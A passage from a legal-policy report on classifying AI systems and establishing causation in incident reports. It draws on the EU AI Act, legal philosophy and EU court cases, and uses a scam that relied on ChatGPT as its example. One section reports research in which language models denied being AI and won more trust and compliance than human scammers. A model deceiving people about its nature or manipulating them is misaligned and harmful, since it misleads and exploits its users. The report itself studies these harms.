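Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, as passed in 2024, defined an AI system in much the same words as the OECD but attached its main duties to high-risk systems. These made, or were a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about a person, for example on a job, a loan or housing. Spam filtering, web hosting and several other technologies were not high-risk unless they made such a decision or were a substantial factor in it. The same software could therefore be high-risk or not, depending on the decision it fed into. The legislature postponed the act's start from February to June 2026 and continued to debate changes, so an investigator should check which text applied on the date of the event.

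The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online intermediaries, defines a recommender system as any fully or partially automated system that a platform uses to suggest or rank information, whether or not the system infers anything.

| Law or standard | Regulated object | Defining test | Left outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | AI system | Seven elements, above all inference | Software that only follows human-written rules, and the Commission's four exclusions |
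| EU AI Act, Article 3(63) | General-purpose AI model | Wide range of tasks; 10^23 training operations as an indicator | Narrow models, such as those that only transcribe speech |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(66) | General-purpose AI system | Built on a general-purpose model and able to serve various purposes | Apps that confine such a model to one purpose, though they can still be AI systems |
| OECD definition | AI system, without legal duties | Inference from inputs to outputs that can influence an environment | Responsibility and liability |
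| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Frontier model and its developer | In California, more than 10^26 training operations | Smaller models, and companies that only carry a model's output |
| Colorado SB 24-205, as passed | High-risk AI system | Substantial factor in a consequential decision | Spam filters, web hosting and similar tools without such a role |
| EU Digital Services Act | Recommender system | Automated suggestion or ranking by a platform | Private messaging, and software that ranks nothing |

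### The Wrong Number chain, link by link

The messages OpenAI traced in this case went to British phones, and the UK is outside the EU. The next table therefore applies the AI Act's definitions to the links as if the same scam had reached people in France or Spain. The Act can apply to a deployer in Cambodia when people in the EU receive the output.

| No. | Link | Class under the EU AI Act | What could change the answer |
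|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scam operators | People, not a system; deployers of ChatGPT | Use that was purely personal and non-professional |
| 2 | Model inside ChatGPT | General-purpose AI model, not a system by itself | Nothing likely |
| 3 | ChatGPT | AI system, and a general-purpose one | Nothing likely |
| 4 | SMS | Not an AI system on the known facts | A trained spam filter in the network, as a separate system |
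| 5, 6 | WhatsApp and Telegram | Delivering a message is not AI | A trained filter or an AI bot, each as a separate system |
| 7 | TikTok | The video recommender is an AI system; hosting and counting likes are not | Evidence that fixed rules chose the videos |
| 8 | Cryptocurrency payment | Not an AI system on the known facts | A fraud check trained on past transactions |
| 9 | Target | A person | Nothing |

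The scammers can't rely on the exemption for personal use, because the Commission treats any activity that brings a regular economic benefit as professional. SB 53 could cover only link 2, and only if its training passed the threshold.

TikTok's recommender fits the Commission's examples of AI, which include learned content recommendations. Sun and colleagues distinguish the recommendation model, which represents a user's preferences, from the recommendation system, which also collects live data and applies business rules such as paid promotion. If a paid promotion pushed a scam video to a user, the business rules would be part of the event even though they are not trained. TikTok's system is separate from ChatGPT because neither is a component of the other and different companies provide them, so the chain contains at least two AI systems.

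**The spam filter.** The Commission's example of supervised learning is a filter trained on emails that people have labelled "spam" or "not spam", so such a filter is an AI system, while a list of banned phrases is not. A filter that uses logistic regression, a long-established statistical method, is harder to classify. It can learn from labelled messages how much weight to give each word, which resembles the Commission's example, but the guidelines also name logistic regression among the methods behind the optimisation exclusion. The better reading is that the exclusion covers software that speeds up or approximates the method, not every program that uses it. Otherwise a filter could stop counting as an AI system just because its developers chose a particular formula. On either reading, a filter that lets a scam message through is a different system from the one that wrote the message, so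 the two belong on separate lines of the incident report.

**A page made with an AI website builder.** Suppose a scammer describes a fake investment site to an AI builder and publishes the code it writes. The builder is an AI system because it infers how to generate content, and the page is its output. The published page follows fixed instructions to show text and pass deposits to a payment service, so it doesn't infer anything.

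In explaining inference, Recital 12 of the Act excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons". Even if the page escapes this exclusion because a model wrote its rules, it meets the definition only if it infers how to generate its outputs. By the same reasoning, the fake trading screen that the more recent Cambodian network made with ChatGPT is not an AI system, even though an AI system produced it.

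The answer changes if the page includes a chat assistant that sends visitors' questions to a model, because that assistant is an AI system even if the rest of the page is not. A scammer who wrote the connecting code and runs the assistant under the site's name may be its provider. If the scammer embedded another company's finished chatbot without modifying it, that company normally remains the provider and the scammer is a deployer. The investigator needs the page's code to tell these cases apart and should save a copy before the site disappears.

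## Settle the links that the definitions leave unclear

Some links stay doubtful even after an investigator has read every definition and guideline. The EU AI Act doesn't settle whether a shopping basket belongs to the same system as the chatbot beside it, and the Commission's guidelines can be read either way on a spam filter that uses logistic regression. Lawmakers could remove some doubts with more exact wording, but others come from cases that nobody had in mind when choosing the words. Legal philosophers have argued about such cases since the 1950s, mostly using the example of a rule against vehicles in a park. The EU's Court of Justice has since faced similar problems with apps, credit scores and hospital software.

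### Vagueness and open texture

Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in "Verifiability" (1945), a paper criticizing a crude version of the theory that a statement's meaning is the method of checking it. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) quotes his examples at length. In one, somebody checks that there is a cat next door by looking at the animal, touching it and making it purr. Later the animal grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. The observer could call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species, and nothing in how people have used the word "cat" makes either answer right.

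Shapiro and Roberts define a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether the word applies. Waismann's German phrase for this meant "the porosity of concepts". The philosopher William Kneale suggested the English term, according to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023).

"Heap" and "pink" are vague because people use them in a fluctuating way, and a more exact rule can fix that. Shapiro and Roberts give the example of agreeing to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. California's lawmakers did much the same when they defined frontier models by the amount of computation used in training. A rule like this can't remove open texture, because nobody knows in advance what will cause the doubt. Waismann imagined a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off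 a new kind of radiation. Chemists could amend their definition to deal with it, but only after they had found it.

Real cases often arise when things that used to occur together start to occur separately. Shapiro and Roberts take an example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. Speakers once assumed that the woman who produced an egg also carried the child. Once medicine had separated the two roles, no one could find out which woman was the real mother by studying the word "mother". People could choose one of them, let the word have several meanings, or coin terms such as "gestational mother".

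Definitions of "AI system" similarly assume that somebody puts the components together before anyone uses the system. AI agents can break this assumption. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on agents and the law, describes a company that takes a language model anyone can download, runs it in a loop and gives it access to a live database. The paper argues that the EU AI Act covers such agents only through broad definitions and two rigid roles, provider and deployer. The paper goes too far in calling all of an agent's intermediate steps unforeseeable, since a company that lets an agent delete records can foresee that it may delete the wrong ones. But suppose the agent finds another company's booking tool halfway through a task and uses it. Even if the log records everything, the word "system" doesn't settle whether the tool became a component or stayed a separate link.

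Missing evidence can look like open texture. Hanoch Ben-Yami's *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (2025) faults Waismann for not properly separating questions about meaning from questions about knowledge, and investigators need to separate them too. The operator can say whether a filter learned from data. But if everyone knows how the filter works and still disagrees about whether the definition covers it, more evidence won't help.

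### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes are doubtful. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case but lack others. On this account, ChatGPT is in the core of "AI system" and the shopping basket is in the penumbra. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Hart took the idea from *McBoyle v. United States*, a 1931 case in which the Supreme Court decided that a law against moving stolen vehicles between states didn't cover a stolen aeroplane.

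Logic can't settle a borderline case, such as Hart's example of whether a toy car counts as a vehicle. Somebody has to take responsibility for the classification and its consequences. The decision can still be rational, but its reasons have to come from some view of what the rule should achieve.

Hart returned to the subject in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, chapter VII of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961). Officials can't give every person separate directions, so the law has to work through general classes of people, acts and things. It succeeds only where most people can recognise members of those classes for themselves. Hart borrowed Waismann's term "open texture" for the cases where they can't, but he used it differently. Brian Bix's *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* (1991) argues that Hart was mainly making a policy argument for applying rules in a way that leaves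 judges some discretion, and did not derive that discretion from the nature of language. If Bix is right, a legislature that prefers stricter rules disagrees with Hart about policy and hasn't misunderstood how words work.

Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor, doubted that a rule's words settle even its core cases. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he asked what Hart would say if local patriots wanted to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park. Fuller argued that people can exclude an ordinary car without thinking only because a noisy car defeats any purpose the rule is likely to have, whether quiet or safety. He also imagined a rule that fines people for sleeping in a railway station. A passenger waiting at 3 a.m. for a delayed train dozes off sitting upright. Another man has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him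 before he falls asleep. Only the passenger has slept, and Fuller asked whether a judge would be disloyal to the law if he fined only the other man.

Fuller added that judges usually have to interpret a sentence, a paragraph or a whole page, not a single word. This applies to "AI system", which appears in the Act's bans and in its reporting duties and has to make sense in both.

Schauer replies that the truck troubles people only because it *is* a vehicle. Nobody would have thought the rule relevant if the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, so the words must carry some meaning before anyone asks about their purpose. Schauer then separates two kinds of difficulty. Sometimes the words don't settle whether the rule applies, as in the philosopher J. L. Austin's example of a bird that meets every test for being a goldfinch and then explodes. At other times the language is clear but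 the result is bad. For example, a law against drawing blood in the street clearly applies to a surgeon who performs an emergency operation there.

In cases like the surgeon's, Fuller would always look for the reasonable result. Schauer thinks a legal system may sometimes have to accept a bad result, because otherwise judges, bureaucrats and police officers could rewrite a rule to produce the outcome they think best, and they may be mistaken.

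An investigator should work out which kind of difficulty a link presents before appealing to the purpose of the law. A payment program that follows fixed rules is clearly not an AI system, even if it loses its customers' money and a regulator would want to know. Schauer's argument is strongest for a compliance officer, who has no authority to extend a statute. It is much weaker for the editors of a voluntary database, who can change their own rules and whose entries don't expose anyone to a penalty.

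### How people apply such rules

Hart and Fuller also disagreed, at least by implication, about how people reason in practice. Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020) tested this in four studies in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*. In the second, 200 volunteers read four scenarios, about vehicles in a park, shoes in a house, sleeping at a station and phones in class. The researchers varied whether the act broke the rule's wording, its purpose, both or neither. For example, if shoes are banned to keep a flat clean, someone who tries on a brand-new pair breaks only the rule's wording, while a barefoot friend with muddy feet breaks only its purpose.

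| Breaks the wording | Breaks the purpose | Estimated share who saw a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 93% |
| Yes | No | 62% |
| No | Yes | 22% |
| No | No | 4% |

Wording therefore mattered more than purpose, though both mattered. Among the 98 volunteers with some legal training, the two middle figures were 58% and 25%. Only the vehicle scenario did not fit this pattern. Its example of breaking the wording but not the purpose was a toy car, which most people apparently considered a toy and not a car.

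The other studies complicate this result. In the third, 175 people judged 24 borderline cases, with separate groups rating the wording, the blame and the violation. In one case, the law forbade drivers to send text messages, and a driver who dictated his messages by voice caused a serious crash. Across the 24 cases, judgments that somebody had broken the rule correlated with blame (0.61) about as strongly as with wording (0.55).

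The fourth study, with 364 people, suggests why the results differ. When participants judged only whether somebody had broken the rule, or judged that and the wording, they rated breaches of wording and breaches of purpose about the same, at 3.46 and 3.54 on a seven-point scale. When they also judged whether the person deserved blame, the scores were 4.58 and 3.45. Struchiner and colleagues think the extra question led people to separate blame from rule-breaking. They also mention that people's idea of a rule may be purely textual, with moral feeling interfering with how they apply it.

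The participants were volunteers from social media, and the researchers told them the purpose of each rule in the story. A compliance officer often has to guess the purpose and has an employer to protect. Still, the last result supports a simple precaution. Report forms can ask how bad the event was and who was at fault in separate boxes from whether the link was an AI system. Otherwise, someone appalled by a scam may stretch the definition to register disapproval. *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy* describes an experiment that separates the issues in a similar way. Some participants chose which of two objects was the better example of a vehicle, while others chose which was the worse violation.

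### Apps, scores and software modules in court

The EU Court of Justice has decided several times where one service or product ends and another begins. The four judgments below don't concern the AI Act, so they don't bind anyone applying its definition of an AI system, but they are the best available guide to how the Court reasons about composite technology.

**Uber Spain (C-434/15).** A taxi drivers' association in Barcelona accused Uber of unfair competition. EU rules on electronic commerce would limit the licences Spain could demand if Uber only ran an online service connecting drivers with passengers, but not if it provided transport. In December 2017 the Court held that the app was an integral part of an overall service whose main component was transport. It accepted that connecting drivers with passengers is in principle a separate service from driving, but found that without the app,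 these non-professional drivers would not have offered rides and passengers would not have used them. It also found that Uber had decisive influence over the conditions of the ride, because it set at least the maximum fare, collected the money before paying the driver a share, and exercised some control over the cars and the drivers' conduct.

**Airbnb Ireland (C-390/18).** Two years later the Court applied the same test and reached the opposite result. A French association had complained that Airbnb was acting as an estate agent without a licence. The Court found that a searchable list of places to rent had value apart from any particular rental, and that hosts and guests could still find each other through estate agents or classified advertisements. Airbnb didn't choose the hosts, and it neither set nor capped their prices, though it offered a tool for estimating a rent. It also handled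 payments and provided ratings, photography and insurance, but these extras did not make it an accommodation provider.

The two judgments help with platforms in a chain. WhatsApp in the Wrong Number scam looks much more like Airbnb than Uber, because it had no influence over what the scammers wrote and they easily moved their targets to Telegram. The developers of the chatbot app AlienChat were closer to Uber, because their system prompt and safety settings shaped every reply.

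The comparison is limited because the Court in *Uber Spain* had to choose one legal label for the whole service, and chose transport, whereas the AI Act doesn't require a single label. A trained model inside a taxi app remains an AI system even if the app as a whole is a transport service. The judgments therefore help to decide which parts belong together, but they shouldn't be used to argue that a component stops being an AI system when it is part of something larger.

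In SCHUFA (C-634/21), a lender refused somebody a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. The applicant asked the agency to explain the score. SCHUFA gave the score and an outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

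In December 2023 the Court held that the score itself is such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court's main reason was that if only the lender's refusal counted, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation of the score, and the lender generally couldn't give one because it didn't have the information.

In *Snitem* (C-329/16), a French trade association and Philips challenged a national rule that required certification of software that helps doctors prescribe. Philips's program for hospitals already carried the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. In December 2017 the EU Court of Justice held that a software function is a medical device if the manufacturer intends it for a specifically medical purpose. Checking a patient's own data for dangerous drug interactions or excessive doses meets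 that test, even though the software never acts on the body, but storing records doesn't. If a program contains both kinds of module, only the medical ones fall under the medical device rules, and the manufacturer has to identify them.

In SCHUFA the Court refused to let a division between two companies put the score outside the law, while in Snitem it divided a single program. The rulings seem to conflict, but dividing the Philips program left no patient without protection, because the module that could miss an overdose still had to meet the rules. Separating the score from the loan refusal would have left the applicant with nobody who both held the explanation and had to give it.

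### Four questions for a doubtful link

1. **Is it a core case?** Compare the link with examples that nobody disputes, such as a public chatbot on one side and a program that only looks up an order number on the other. If it matches one of them, stop here.
2. **What is the rule for?** Use the purpose of the provision at stake, because the same Act may ban one thing and merely require a report about another.
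3. **Would leaving the link out open a gap in protection?** Ask who would then have to act, and whether that company holds the information it would need.
4. **Can the parts be separated?** Check whether each part would be useful without the other, and whether one company controls how the other part behaves.

The question about gaps can settle which of two readings to use only if the words allow both. In SCHUFA, the Court relied on "decision" being a broad word before it relied on the gap.

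Suppose the payment service in Wrong Number had bought fraud scores from a specialist vendor. The vendor's model, which learned from past transactions, gives each deposit a score from 0 to 100. The payment service's program holds any deposit that scores 80 or more and releases the rest. A victim's deposit scores 78 and goes through. The vendor's scoring software is an AI system, but the status of the small program that applies the threshold is unclear.

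| Question | Answer for the threshold program | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Core case? | No, and taken alone it is a core case of ordinary software | An employee typed the number 80, and the program infers nothing |
| Purpose? | Include it | The score affects the victim only through the threshold |
| Gap? | Yes, if it is left out | The vendor can say that it only supplied a number, and the payment service can say that it runs no AI |
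| Separable? | Yes | The payment service could use the threshold with another vendor's scores |

If the investigator stops at the first answer, the report will describe an AI system that worked correctly, flagging the deposit as fairly suspicious, and ordinary software that then released the money. That is accurate, but it leaves out the most useful fact, that somebody set the threshold too high for this kind of fraud.

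It is better to ask whether the threshold is a separate program or part of how the payment service configured the scoring system. Sun and colleagues count configuration as part of a system, and a threshold that turns every score into an outcome fits that description. The reasoning in SCHUFA supports the same conclusion, because the outcome here depends entirely on the score. The answer would change if the payment program also used the account's age and the deposit's size, or if an employee reviewed doubtful cases and often overruled the score. The program would then do more than turn scores into outcomes, and the report should list it as a separate link that received an AI output.

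Treating the threshold as configuration makes the payment service a deployer that set up the system. The vendor remains the provider, so the payment service does not become responsible for the vendor's product. This also does not necessarily make a report compulsory, because the AI Act's high-risk class for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

If the same arrangement refused loans, the scoring system would normally be classed as high-risk under the EU AI Act. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that each company's duties under the Act depend on the system's risk category. A threshold that wrongly turned away hundreds of borrowers could therefore have to be reported if it is part of the system, and might go unreported if it isn't. Either way, the report's writer should list the threshold on its own line, note that its classification is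 doubtful and explain the choice.

### Drafting for cases that nobody has foreseen

Lawmakers can leave questions like this to investigators and courts, or try to answer them in the text. One method is to use broad words and publish guidance on them, as the EU did with Article 3(1) and the Commission's guidelines. The Council of Europe, the European human rights organisation, did the same in its 2024 convention on AI. According to the explanatory note, which Sun and colleagues reproduce, the drafters adopted the OECD's definition because they wanted legal certainty in words abstract enough to still apply as technology changes. They added that the definition is meant only for the convention. Each country may specify it further in its own law but may not narrow its scope.

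Broad wording lasts a long time but leaves the hard decisions for later. Guidance may be inconsistent, as the Commission's is on older AI methods, and a court may take years to correct it. Some words are so broad that they have no clear core of meaning. Schauer mentions a Montana law that required drivers only to be reasonable and prudent about speed. The state's supreme court struck it down in 1998. Colorado's "substantial factor" test for high-risk systems is less open-ended, but two companies could easily apply it differently to the same software.

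A list that officials can amend gives quicker answers. The Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined an AI system as software that used any of the techniques in an annex, which the Commission could update. The annex included statistical approaches and search methods, so the logistic regression filter would clearly have counted as AI, as would the chess program that the Commission now excludes. The same entries could have covered much ordinary statistical software. The final Act dropped the list of techniques but still lists high-risk uses in an annex that the Commission can amend.

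Lists need updating because narrow wording becomes outdated. The experiment by Struchiner and colleagues included a ban on sending texts while driving. The ban's drafters had in mind a driver holding a phone, and the average participant could not say clearly whether dictating a message broke it.

Under a deeming clause, the law treats one thing as another, whatever it would ordinarily be. Under the AI Act, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market counts as the provider, even if it built none of it. The Act as adopted in 2024 also treated any system on the high-risk list as high-risk if it profiles people, which removed an exception that the company might otherwise have claimed. Clauses like these settle the matter without requiring people to agree on what "provider" really means. They can also cover harmless cases, so they work best for a narrow problem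 that lawmakers already understand.

The case for certainty is strongest where a company faces a short deadline and a penalty. Exact wording also has a political advantage because, as Struchiner and colleagues point out, legislators who disagree about values can still agree on a text. The case for flexibility rests on how fast the technology changes. Hart observed that people continually invent variants of familiar things, and few inventions have produced them as quickly as AI. A reporting duty that is slightly too broad also creates only some unnecessary paperwork, which is a smaller problem than losing information that nobody else may have. For reporting, this justifies keeping the broad definition and adding certainty only at the links between components, where companies are most likely to blame each other.

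A clause for those links could count a component as part of an AI system if it turns the system's output into an action without review by a person. That would settle whether the fraud threshold is part of the system. It would leave some cases unclear, though, because an employee might approve every score without reading it. Drafters could add that such approval isn't review, but the investigator would still have to find out whether the employee had read the scores.

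## Decide whether the AI link is tied to the harm

An AI system can be part of a chain without contributing to the harm. If a scammer uses a chatbot to plan lunch and then writes the fraudulent message alone, the scam involved AI, but the victim would have lost the money without it. After classifying the links, the investigator therefore has to ask whether the AI link made a difference. How much of a difference it must have made depends on the rule, and the wording of the rules varies widely.

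### How the tests are worded

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report an "incident or malfunctioning" that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the listed harms. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* explains this duty using a but-for test, in which the provider asks whether "the harm in its concrete form" would still have happened without the incident or malfunction. The Commission invited comments on the draft in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

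The Commission's draft accepts indirect causes. Its examples include a doctor who relies on a wrong analysis of a medical image and a lender who refuses a loan because of a wrong credit score. A person who acts between the AI's output and the harm therefore doesn't break the connection. But the next paragraph limits causation to the system's intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable misuse, and excludes incidents that result from "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors" by users.

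The OECD's definition, which the Commission reproduces, also covers harm that follows "directly or indirectly" from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system, so harm from ordinary use counts.

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to imagine the event without the system's action, output, omission or delegated authority, and to ask whether the harm would "probably have occurred in substantially the same way". The AI must have played an important role, but it need not be the only or main cause. If a company's ordinary access controls fail and expose data from its AI programme, the event falls outside the database because no AI component caused the leak.

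CSET asks for a closer connection but less certainty. According to the field descriptions in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, annotators answer yes, no or maybe to whether the technology can be "directly and clearly linked" to the outcome. A yes requires that they can link its behaviour directly to the harm and that the harm "may not have occurred" if the technology had acted differently.

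Two American regulators ask for less. Part 803 of the Food and Drug Administration's regulations requires manufacturers to report when information reasonably suggests that a medical device "may have caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, hardly asks about causes, and its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report certain crashes if the car's automation was "engaged at any time" from 30 seconds before the crash until its end.

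| Test | Key words | What must connect to the harm | Misuse and user error |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, draft guidance | "harm in its concrete form" | An incident or malfunction | Foreseeable misuse can count; unexpected use and errors don't |
| OECD | "directly or indirectly" | Development, use or malfunction | Use counts, with no stated exception |
| Atherton and McGregor | "in substantially the same way" | An action, output, omission or delegated authority | Misuse counts |
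| CSET | "directly and clearly linked" | The technology's behaviour | Annotators record intent separately |
| US medical-device rules | "may have caused or contributed to" | The device | User error counts |
| NHTSA | "engaged at any time" | Automation switched on within the window | Makes no difference to the duty |

### Choosing what to compare the event with

The result of a but-for test depends on what the investigator imagines removing from the event. Suppose an AI tool misses a tumour that the doctor, working alone, would also have missed. The Commission's test removes only the malfunction. A working tool would have pointed the doctor to the tumour, so the malfunction caused the harm. Under Atherton and McGregor's quick-reference table, the test is whether the harm would have happened "without the AI system". The doctor would still have missed the tumour, so the tool does not count as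 a cause. Their fuller wording also covers omissions, so it gives the same answer as the Commission's test. Editors should use the fuller wording, because under the short one, no tool would count as a cause if it did no worse than the person it assists.

To judge whether a chatbot contributed to a scam, it is better to compare the scam with the same one run without AI than with one run on another company's chatbot. If OpenAI had blocked the Wrong Number scammers earlier, they could have moved to a rival chatbot and perhaps taken the same money from the same people. A rival is nearly always available, so comparing with one would imply that hardly any chatbot ever contributes to a scam.

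The investigator should also remove only the AI link and leave the rest of the chain in place. Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include human operators and workflows. Removing that whole system from Wrong Number would also remove the scammers, and no case could fail the test. The guide avoids this by requiring the AI component itself to have contributed to the harm.

The phrase "in its concrete form" is stricter about details than "in substantially the same way". For example, a victim might send scammers £300 on Monday instead of Thursday because an AI translation sped up the conversation. Read literally, the Commission's wording could make Monday's loss a different harm, while a database editor would probably say it would have happened anyway. The editor's answer is more sensible here, because nobody learns anything about the risks of AI from a three-day difference.

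But-for tests also fail when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a low score from either of two credit agencies, and AI errors at both agencies give the same applicant a low score. Correcting only one score would not have prevented the refusal, so neither error passes the test, even though the two together caused the refusal. A "contributed to" test covers both agencies. An investigator who has to use a but-for test should ask whether the refusal would have happened without both errors, and report both if it would not.

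### When the system did what the user asked

The tests differ most on misuse. In Wrong Number, ChatGPT translated text for the scammers, and the harm came from how they used the translations.

Under the Commission's draft, the investigator first has to find an incident or a malfunction. A malfunction is a function that does not perform as intended, or a failure to reach the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation, so an accurate translation is not a malfunction. The draft describes an incident as a "not planned/programmed deviation in the characteristics of performance", and its examples are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. None of these happened in Wrong Number, so on the draft's wording there is no incident and the investigator never reaches the question of causation. The draft covers only high-risk systems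 in any case, but the same reasoning would apply to a high-risk system that someone misused without making it fail.

There is a case for a wider reading. The Act names incidents and malfunctions separately, which suggests that an incident can be something other than a failure. The draft acknowledges this but adds that readers should not treat the distinction as strict. It also cites the OECD's definition, under which harm from use is enough, in the same paragraph as its own narrow description. The Commission says it wants to align with the OECD wherever possible. DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of undefined and vague terms in the definition of a serious incident. "Incident" deserves some of that criticism, because under the narrow reading it adds almost nothing to "malfunctioning".

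The reference to foreseeable misuse still has a purpose on the narrow reading, so it doesn't settle the matter. It covers misuse that reveals a failure. Suppose a provider promises in its documentation that its system will refuse to write fraudulent messages, but the system writes one when a scammer openly asks. That is a malfunction during foreseeable misuse, and the draft's exclusion shouldn't apply. The scammer's use is wrong but not unexpected, since OpenAI publishes reports about scammers who use ChatGPT.

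In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, a scam in which criminals befriend or court a victim for weeks before steering them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Models from all the major vendors they tested denied being AI even when a user's prompt explicitly asked them to disclose it. Three widely used content filters detected none of the romance-baiting conversations. Gressel and colleagues think this is mainly because the conversations look harmless from outside.

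Under the Commission's draft, a model's denial that it is an AI would be a malfunction if the provider had documented that the model would always admit to being one, but might not be if the provider had promised nothing. Tying malfunction to the provider's own documentation gives companies a reason to promise less, unless the authorities also set a minimum for what the documentation must cover.

Atherton and McGregor reach the opposite conclusion on misuse. A deepfake (a synthetic imitation of a real person) used in a scam can count as an incident "even if the generation tool functioned as designed". The incident may begin when somebody sends the target deceptive AI-generated material, before any money moves. If a cloned voice convinces a victim to pay but a bank employee stops the payment, the event is a near harm. It usually isn't one if the system's own safeguard stops the harm.

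By this standard, Wrong Number belongs in the database if the AI text or translation made a difference. It plausibly did, because the operators used ChatGPT for conversations in languages such as Spanish and Swahili, which a crew without translators could hardly have held. CSET's test is harder to pass. The opening text led to the first contact, but a human scammer set the tasks and demanded the money, so an annotator could reasonably answer "maybe".

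These results differ because the institutions want to learn different things. The Commission is building a warning system for faulty products, and a provider can repair a fault more easily than it can stop every dishonest customer. The database collects harms whatever their origin. But the Commission's exclusion of unexpected errors works badly even for product safety. The first time nurses misread a confusing screen, the error may be unexpected, so no report is due and the provider may not learn to expect it. Medical-device law in the United States counts user error, and the EU's own definition of a medical-device incident includes "use-error due to ergonomic features". A similar phrase in the AI guidance would fix much of this problem without covering every careless mistake.

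### A constructed example with 1,000 targets

Even when misuse counts, somebody has to estimate whether the victim would have lost the money without AI. The following numbers are invented to show how the estimate works.

Suppose scammers send a human-written script to 1,000 people, and 20 of them lose money. They then send an AI-written version to 1,000 similar people, and 50 lose money. Assume that everyone who would have fallen for the human script also falls for the AI version. Then 20 of the 50 victims would have lost money anyway, and the AI text caused the other 30 losses, which is (50 − 20) / 50 = 60% of the total.

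| | 50 people lose money | 30 people lose money |
|---|---|---|
| Would have lost it to the human script | 20 | 20 |
| Extra victims because of the AI text | 30 | 10 |
| Share owed to AI | 60% | 33% |
| More probable than not for a given victim? | Yes | No |

Nobody can tell which of the 50 victims are the extra 30, so each has a 60% chance of being one of them, which meets a test of "more probable than not". If the AI text produces only 30 losses, the chance is (30 − 20) / 30 = 33%, and the test fails for every victim, although ten people lost money who would otherwise have kept it. The test is met only when the AI text produces more than 40 losses, double the number from the human script. If an AI tool makes a scam 90% more effective, the test therefore fails for every victim.

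The assumption matters more for the second result than for the first. Suppose the AI text spares eight people whom the human script would have fooled, perhaps because its tone puts them off. Only 12 of the 30 victims would then have lost money with the human script too, so the share owed to AI rises to 18 out of 30, or 60%. Dropping the assumption can only raise the share, so both results are minimums, but the true share for the second could be much higher than 33%. Both results also depend on the two groups being similar, which investigators of a real scam can seldom guarantee.

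AI can add victims by helping scammers reach more people, as well as by making their messages more persuasive. Suppose AI text is no more convincing than the human script, but lets the same crew contact 5,000 people instead of 1,000. If 2% of the people contacted lose money either way, the number of victims rises from 20 to 100, and 80% of them are attributable to AI. An investigator who compared only the quality of the messages would attribute none of the harm to AI.

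Whether a provider must report the 33% case depends on the standard of proof. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the duty in Article 73 begins when the provider establishes a causal link or a "reasonable likelihood" of one. A one-in-three chance could be a reasonable likelihood. The Commission's draft uses "reasonably likely" and "more probable" in the same bracket as though they were interchangeable, so two providers with the same evidence could reach different decisions. The final guidance should choose one. "Reasonably likely" suits a warning system better, because a report is a much smaller burden on the provider than a finding of fault. An American manufacturer of medical devices would have to report at 33%, since the device may have contributed to the harm.

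A database editor can instead apply the test to the whole campaign. Atherton and McGregor allow a coordinated operation to be one incident if a source presents it as a bounded operation with the same actors, tools, targets and objective. The editor can then ask whether the campaign would have done substantially the same harm without AI. It would not have, because 30 victims is 50% more than 20. The record can therefore include the campaign without claiming that AI caused any particular person to lose their savings.

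### What researchers have measured

Real investigators seldom know how many people would have lost money without AI, the equivalent of the 20. The closest measurement comes from an experiment by Gressel and colleagues, in which 22 participants were told they would chat with two people over seven days. One partner was a human operator, and the other was a language model set up to imitate the way people text. Participants trusted the model significantly more (p = 0.007) and complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the human's.

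The same formula gives (46 − 18) / 46 = 61%, nearly the same share as in the first constructed case. With 22 participants, though, those rates represent roughly ten people versus four. If two fewer people had complied with the model, the share would have dropped to 50% and failed the test. The experiment also measured compliance with requests, not money lost. Real scammers drop unpromising targets early and choose people for their wealth and vulnerability, so the rates could differ for actual victims.

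This design improves on the constructed example because each participant talked to both partners, so researchers can count the people who complied with the human but not with the model. That count directly tests the assumption that anyone who complies with a human would also comply with the model. A larger study of this kind, with a small payment as the outcome, would give investigators a much better starting figure.

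*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) describes the experiment as direct evidence that generative AI already outperforms human operators at building trust and gaining compliance. That claim is too strong for an experiment with 22 people. The paper also finds that no existing framework models the complete chain from an attacker's capabilities to a victim's decision in enough detail for reproducible analysis, and it proposes one. This gap is a good reason not to put a percentage based on general research in an incident report.

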